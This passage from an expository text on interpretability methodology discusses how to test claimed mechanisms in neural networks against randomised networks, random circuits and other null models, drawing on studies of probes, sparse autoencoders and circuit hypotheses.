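Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. Patching can show that some components are sufficient to change a behaviour. Calling them "the mechanism" also implies that they are necessary and that no other components would be sufficient, which can be false if the network has redundant components. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations that fit their evidence equally well.

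A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. The strength of each claim was inferred from verbs such as "encodes", so the study measures wording, not how often the findings are wrong.

Their third level is less of an obstacle in a network than elsewhere, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change, while nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The remaining difficulty is deciding which change the claim refers to. Joshi and colleagues say that a claim of necessity requires specifying what stays fixed. ACDC's results were opposite when activations were replaced with zeros rather than corrupted activations, which shows how much such choices can matter.

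Pragmatists put less weight on finding the true mechanism. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, having several circuits that fit equally well hardly matters if each lets an engineer fix the problem.

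Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers trained on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed. A pragmatist could answer that testing on the new data would have revealed this failure more directly than a theorem whose assumptions nobody can verify. Joshi and colleagues themselves call counterfactual guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

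The pragmatic reply is strongest when researchers can test a method in the situation where they will use it. It is weaker for cases like new jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), because researchers can't test a method on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

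## Testing a claimed mechanism against randomised networks

Some interpretability results would appear in any network, whatever it has learned. A researcher can check for this by repeating the analysis on a network that cannot contain the claimed mechanism, such as one with random weights.

In the best-known study of this kind, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels (small cubes of the scanned brain) that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and the threshold is p < 0.001, about 50 of them will be significant by chance alone.

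*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. It uses "dead salmon" to mean a system that is known to contain no relevant mechanism, but for which a full analysis still returns an explanation.

### Sentiment in a random network

The paper's simplest example uses BERT, a language model, with randomly initialised weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. They then correlated the principal components of each layer (its main directions of variation) with whether the review was positive or negative. Some components correlated at p < 0.05, although the network had not been trained.

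The researchers deliberately left out a correction for multiple tests to imitate the salmon study, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant with one. If they had tested 20 components in each of 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 correlations would have been significant by chance alone. With 300 sentences, an uncorrected test requires a correlation of about 0.11, while a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, requires about 0.21.

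They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from a layer's activations, and it did better than guessing. A correction does not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a sentence containing "awful" leaves a trace of that vector in the average. The probe can learn from the labels which traces go with bad reviews. Its success shows that the random layers preserve information about the words, not that the network computes sentiment.

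### Ranking the real network among random ones

To catch this kind of error, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with randomised versions of itself:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences or how closely a circuit reproduces the network's output.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record the statistic.
3. Make B randomised networks with the same architecture. Rerun the whole method on each one, including any training or searching, and record the same statistic.
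4. Count the randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is (1 + this count) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were just another randomised network, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 20 randomised networks, it would rank first 4.8% of the time (1 in 21), so 20 are enough to reach significance at the 5% level. But if one randomised network does equally well, the p-value rises to 0.095. With 100 randomised networks, the result is still significant if up to four match the trained network.

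The choice of layer has to be part of the method too. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and applies a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 randomised networks, because the smallest possible p-value with 100 is 0.0099, above the corrected threshold of 0.0042. Using the accuracy of the best layer as the statistic, with the best layer chosen separately for each randomised network, takes less computation. Twenty randomised networks are then enough again, although the result no longer identifies which layer matters.

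### Three probing results

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | every layer better, with large effects | no layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | accuracy highest in the middle layers | only the middle layers significantly better |
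| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | word embeddings about 100 standard deviations better | final layers about 25 standard deviations better |

The sentiment result shows that this probe, on these sentences, cannot distinguish between what BERT learned and what any network of the same shape would preserve. Trained BERT may still represent sentiment. The effect sizes relative to the randomised networks did increase in the later layers.

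For the places, the researchers randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Most of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings, and the trained layers added a small but clear amount. If the researchers had compared the last layer only with guessing, they would have credited all of this information to the model's computation.

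In the part-of-speech task, the layers that failed the test still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the embeddings, and the random layers preserve it. The paper therefore focuses on the gain over the randomised networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants:

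- The model at the start of training.
- The trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the original embeddings.
- A control that keeps the trained weights but gives each token new random noise as its embedding every time it appears.

The study sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature based on the text that activated it. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. A feature scores well if its description lets the model judge this accurately.

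In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues also found that such scores separated trained from random networks, but it used only one-layer transformers.

Features in the randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. One responded to "trainers", and another responded to "Stark" whether the text was about a university or Tony Stark. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. One responded to phrases about economic development.

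A feature for the token "Stark" gets a high score because it is easy to describe correctly. The score therefore measures how predictable a feature is, which is weak evidence about whether the network had to learn it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that only the trained network had features with both a wide spread and a high score. The share of such features would be a better statistic for the ranking test than the average score.

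### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Interventions can also support a false mechanism. Researchers often rotate a layer's activations for an interchange intervention, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the map, almost any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task.

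The proof assumes that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that, for any output, each layer has an activation that produces it. The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, calculates the algorithm's variables and stores them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map looks up an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network still has to solve the task, because the map and its reverse cancel out when nothing is swapped, and the network gives its own answer.

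This theorem does not cover random networks, since they don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested random networks experimentally, using reversible neural networks as the maps. On a task similar to the shape-pairs task, an alignment with a small random network reached more than 80% interchange accuracy. On indirect object identification (IOI), alignments with random Pythia models of every size tested reached 100%.

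Such a result would fail the ranking test. If every randomised network scores 100%, a trained network can at best tie with them, so the p-value is 1. This would happen even if the trained network implemented the algorithm, because a map this flexible gives every network the same score.

Linear maps reflected the model's training better. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear maps more believable, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear maps' accuracy also sometimes exceeded the model's own, so they too may have learned part of the task.

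Sutter and colleagues also tested the flexible maps on names that were not in the data used to fit the maps, and accuracy was low. The problem had not shown up in tests on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers should therefore hold out whole names or topics, not just individual prompts.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A randomised network is a weak comparison for a circuit, because it can't perform the task at all. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead compared circuits with others in the same trained network. They first defined three strict tests:

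- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to get the better score.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, the score of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the full network.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied these tests to six published circuits, two of which came from networks compiled from known programs:

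| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The last two are standard references for judging automatic methods such as ACDC, so a method that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their faults. Removing 20% of the edges made little difference to two of the circuits found in trained models.

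All three tests start by assuming that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the evidence against it is too weak. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, just as it makes PC more likely to remove an edge. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of the difference between the circuit and the network, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the network fails, while one that is far worse as often as it is far better passes.

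Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, in which the circuit has to beat random circuits. To show at the 5% level that a circuit is more faithful than 90% of random ones, a researcher needs at least 29 random circuits, all less faithful than the circuit being tested. The published circuits were far from random by this comparison, though most failed the strict tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the closest existing version of the testing it recommends, and extends the approach to other methods. Later circuit studies, including those on resampled prompts and certified circuits in the last section, have focused more on whether a circuit is stable.

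### Choosing what to randomise

A null model is useful only if it removes what the claim is about and leaves the rest as unchanged as possible. The main options are suited to different questions:

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the trained network and its activations | Are the activations related to the label at all? |
| All weights random | the architecture and the input text | Does the finding depend on training? |
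| Random layers, trained embeddings | the architecture and the word vectors | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block reinitialised | all the other blocks | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of a layer | all linear information in the layer | Does the finding depend on particular neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | what the network learned early on | Did the finding appear together with the ability? |
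| Random circuit | the whole trained network | Is this circuit better than an arbitrary one? |

Shuffling the labels corresponds to shuffling the columns of a data table. It would not have revealed a problem with the probe on random BERT, because that probe predicts the labels better than chance.

An ordinary linear probe works equally well on a layer before and after a random rotation, so the trained network scores the same as every null model built this way, regardless of what it has learned. But the rotation is a stringent test of a claim that one neuron encodes sentiment, because it spreads that neuron's signal across the whole layer.

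Reinitialising one block can also mislead, because the later blocks then receive activations unlike any from training. A finding may disappear because of this general disruption, even if the reinitialised block did not contain the mechanism.

Weights can be randomised in different ways. Heap and colleagues found that networks with noise matched to the trained weights resembled the trained network more than the untrained model did. They suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who compared the trained network only with the untrained model might mistake a difference in weight size for a learned feature.

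Randomised networks also take more compute, because each one needs its own sparse autoencoder. Rotations and shuffled labels need at most one more run of the network. Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens for each autoencoder, so 20 randomised networks would take 2 billion tokens per layer.

### Whether a random network is a fair comparison

One objection to these tests is that a random network's architecture still passes information forward, and its input is still text that people wrote. Heap and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say that an autoencoder trained on a random transformer may correctly describe the simple computation the network performs.

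Heap and colleagues support this with a small model. Suppose each input x is a mixture of a few rarely active features z, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. A random layer with weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which is a different mixture of the same features, so an autoencoder could still find those features. In experiments, random networks with a non-linear layer also seemed to make their inputs sparser, including inputs that were pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results on transformers.

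The type of data probably matters too. In a study of chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that individual words are already rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data.

This objection limits what a researcher can conclude from a failed test. A feature found in both trained and random networks may be real, and the trained network may use it. But it does not show that the network learned anything, so the evidence for a learned mechanism must still be stronger in the trained network than in the random one.

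Some randomised networks are also too easy to beat. Almost any circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), even one with many unnecessary edges, will outperform a circuit from a network that can't do the task. A random circuit in the trained network is a more informative comparison when testing a claimed IOI circuit.

### What passing the test establishes

A finding that passes a test against networks with all their weights randomised depends on training, but its explanation may still be wrong. For example, training may give "awful" and "dreadful" similar representations because people use them in similar sentences. A probe trained with only "awful" labelled as negative would then also classify "dreadful" as negative, so it would be more accurate than on a random network. The network has learned that the two words are used similarly, but it need not compute the sentiment of a review.

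*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates the possible failures in a similar way. Standard statistics can deal with chance findings, and null models address much of the gap between what researchers measure and what they claim. Neither helps when several explanations fit equally well. In the earlier example of two redundant components, a circuit containing either one could outperform every null model.

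Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses what the researcher found. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can accurately predict when a feature is active without confirming that the feature has any causal role. The neuron u from the last section is an extreme case, because it matched a sentence's sentiment but no later layer used it. If training had produced u, a probe on it could easily beat every randomised network. Replacing u's value with the one from a sentence of the opposite sentiment would expose the error, because the network's answer would stay the same.
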